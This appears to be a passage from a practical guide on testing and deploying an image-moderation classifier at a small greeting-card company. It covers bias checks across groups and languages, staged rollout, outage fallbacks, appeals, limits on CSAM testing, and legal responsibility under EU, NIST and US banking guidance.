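### Test groups, languages and picture types

A classifier with an overall false-positive rate of 1.1% could have a much higher rate for some customers. Safe pictures are plentiful, so this is the easiest gap to test for. The company takes a random sample of 600 safe pictures of women and 600 of men. The classifier flags 24 of the pictures of women (4%) and six of the pictures of men (1%). The 95% interval for the difference is roughly one to five percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall rate is low because most of the cards show flowers, animals or cakes.

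The company can accept this gap for the held pictures, because a person will release any held by mistake. It also needs to check whether the gap exists above 0.8, where it blocks pictures automatically. If so, it could have people review those pictures too, or try another classifier.

The deployer should also separate its results by picture type. Customers can ask for photographs, watercolours or collages, and some upload a photograph to edit. A classifier's performance can vary a lot between these types, as the tests on generated images showed, so a good average may mostly reflect the most common style.

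The company's text filter receives the prompt, which the image classifier does not, and some customers write in Polish or Spanish. For each language, fluent speakers should label a sample of prompts, including some the filter passed. The company should test the original prompts rather than English translations, because a translator may replace a slur with a polite word.

With enough comparisons, some gaps will appear by chance. If the company tests 20 groups at the 5% level and none really differ, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different. It should retest a surprising gap on new pictures before acting on it.

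### Rehearse, then switch it on

The company used data from the first silent run to choose a threshold. It now does a second, shorter silent run with the whole process in place, to find problems before they affect customers. The software records what it would have blocked, and reviewers work through a real queue, but customers still get their pictures. Based on the labels, the company expects about 143 flags a day. If there are 400, or none, something is wrong with the software or the traffic has changed.

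DoorDash introduced its system for phone calls in similar stages. The system first analysed every call without acting, while people reviewed the flagged conversations and adjusted the categories and thresholds. In the last stage, it acted automatically, for example by ending a call.

The company also has to decide what happens when the classifier doesn't respond. If it releases pictures unchecked, an hour's outage lets through about three unsafe pictures that the classifier would have caught, on top of the 24 or so it misses on a normal day. An unnoticed month-long outage would let through almost 2,000, so an alarm matters more than the choice between blocking and releasing pictures during a short interruption. The company holds pictures for ten minutes, then switches to a backup classifier. DoorDash does something similar for chat. If its own servers fail, it falls back on an outside moderation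 service, which Pereira calls slower but "better than nothing". The backup needs its own threshold, and the company should test it before an outage.

Customers need a way to appeal, so each blocked picture gets a button that sends it to a person, preferably someone who can't see the classifier's score. If nine out of ten appeals succeed, the automatic threshold is probably too low for some kind of picture. But a low number of appeals doesn't prove that mistakes are rare, because most people just try again. Appeals also don't reveal misses, so once a month the company labels a few hundred newly generated pictures that the classifier passed. The company reruns the classifier on a control set to detect changes in the classifier itself.

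QCon AI's *After It Works*, the summary of a talk on DoorDash's moderation platform, recommends measuring success by the drop in incidents rather than by model accuracy. Pereira reports that verbal abuse incidents fell by about 50% after DoorDash introduced SafeChat. Incident counts measure what the company cares about, but only where people report the harm, and somebody who makes an obscene card on purpose won't report it.

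### What a small company can't test

The procedure doesn't work for CSAM, because the company can't lawfully assemble a test set. Larger companies face legal limits too. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible".

The company can still test parts of the system in two ways, though neither measures recall. It can run a CSAM classifier on lawful pictures, such as staff members' family photographs used with permission, to see how often the classifier wrongly flags them. It can also send a simulated flag through its software to check that the picture disappears from the customer's screen and reaches the right reviewer.

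A deployer has to rely on the supplier for recall figures. It should ask for the details that François and colleagues want on model cards, and for the threshold used to produce the results. OpenAI's model card includes much of this information, and ROOST notes that the card covers both photographs and AI-generated material.

The company can use such figures to estimate roughly how many images it is missing. Suppose its reviewers confirm nine abuse images in a year. With a recall of 90%, there were probably about ten in total, and with a recall of 61%, about 15. The classifier would then have missed between one and six. This assumes that the company's images resemble the supplier's test set, and with such small numbers chance could easily change the estimate.

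Specialist partners can do some of the work that the company can't. Thorn offers AI companies expert consultation and child-safety red teaming, a deliberate search for ways a system could produce or spread abuse. The closed test servers that François and colleagues propose would help even more.

OpenAI's guidance for developers also lists tools for detecting known CSAM. These use perceptual hashes, digital fingerprints that still match after someone resizes or compresses a picture. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection charity, offers eligible small businesses a hash-matching service that needs little technical expertise, and the Tech Coalition, an industry group, has a free programme for start-ups. The card company should use hash matching on customers' uploaded photographs. It won't help with pictures from the company's own generator, because a newly made picture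 doesn't match any stored hash.

After a classifier flags a suspicious picture, somebody has to review and report it. ROOST's free Coop software provides review queues, appeals, analytics and reporting to NCMEC. The deployer has to run the software on its own servers and find trained reviewers, which may cost more than the classifier would have.

### Who is responsible if it fails?

The deployer is mostly responsible for a borrowed classifier. Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, provide software "as is", without a warranty, so the publisher of a free classifier has usually promised nothing about its accuracy. Hosted services also leave much of the responsibility to the deployer. OpenAI's child-safety guidance makes developers responsible for ensuring that their users follow the law. It also describes its recommendations as neither legal advice nor a "universal standard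 of care", so a company that follows all of them can't assume it has met its legal duties.

A paying customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a deployer using a free download usually has nobody to negotiate with. The most useful terms for validation are error rates for a named version, notice before that version changes, and permission to publish test results.

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of a component for it to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that release a component to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless it is a general-purpose AI model. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027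 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The card company's filter would be outside this rule even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary content moderation. But the list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so whether the rule applies can depend on how a deployer uses the flags. If a delivery platform in the EU used a chat classifier to decide which couriers to suspend, its system could count as high-risk, and the classifier's supplier might then have to give the platform documentation.

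The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Small companies are exempt from this requirement and from the requirement to run an internal complaints system.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations have policies for risks from third-party software and data, monitor third-party models, and plan for their failure. These recommendations cover much of the procedure above, but the framework is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable miss rate or a minimum sample size.

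Banks have the longest history of official guidance on borrowed models. In 2011, US regulators told banks to ask vendors for test results and known limitations, and to validate their own use of the product as well. The regulators suggested relying more on benchmarks and on checking how outputs respond to changed inputs if a bank couldn't see how a vendor's model worked. A deployer using a hosted classifier is in much the same position.

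Those regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version, published by the Federal Reserve as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still has a section on vendor and other third-party products, though the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes its expectations for validating them as "streamlined". The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

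The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it would probably not help a bank that screened customers' messages with Llama Guard, a language model that generates its verdict. An older image classifier that only calculates a score might fit the guidance's definition of a model. But the regulators expect the guidance to be most useful for models that support significant business lines, and few banks would put an image classifier in that category.
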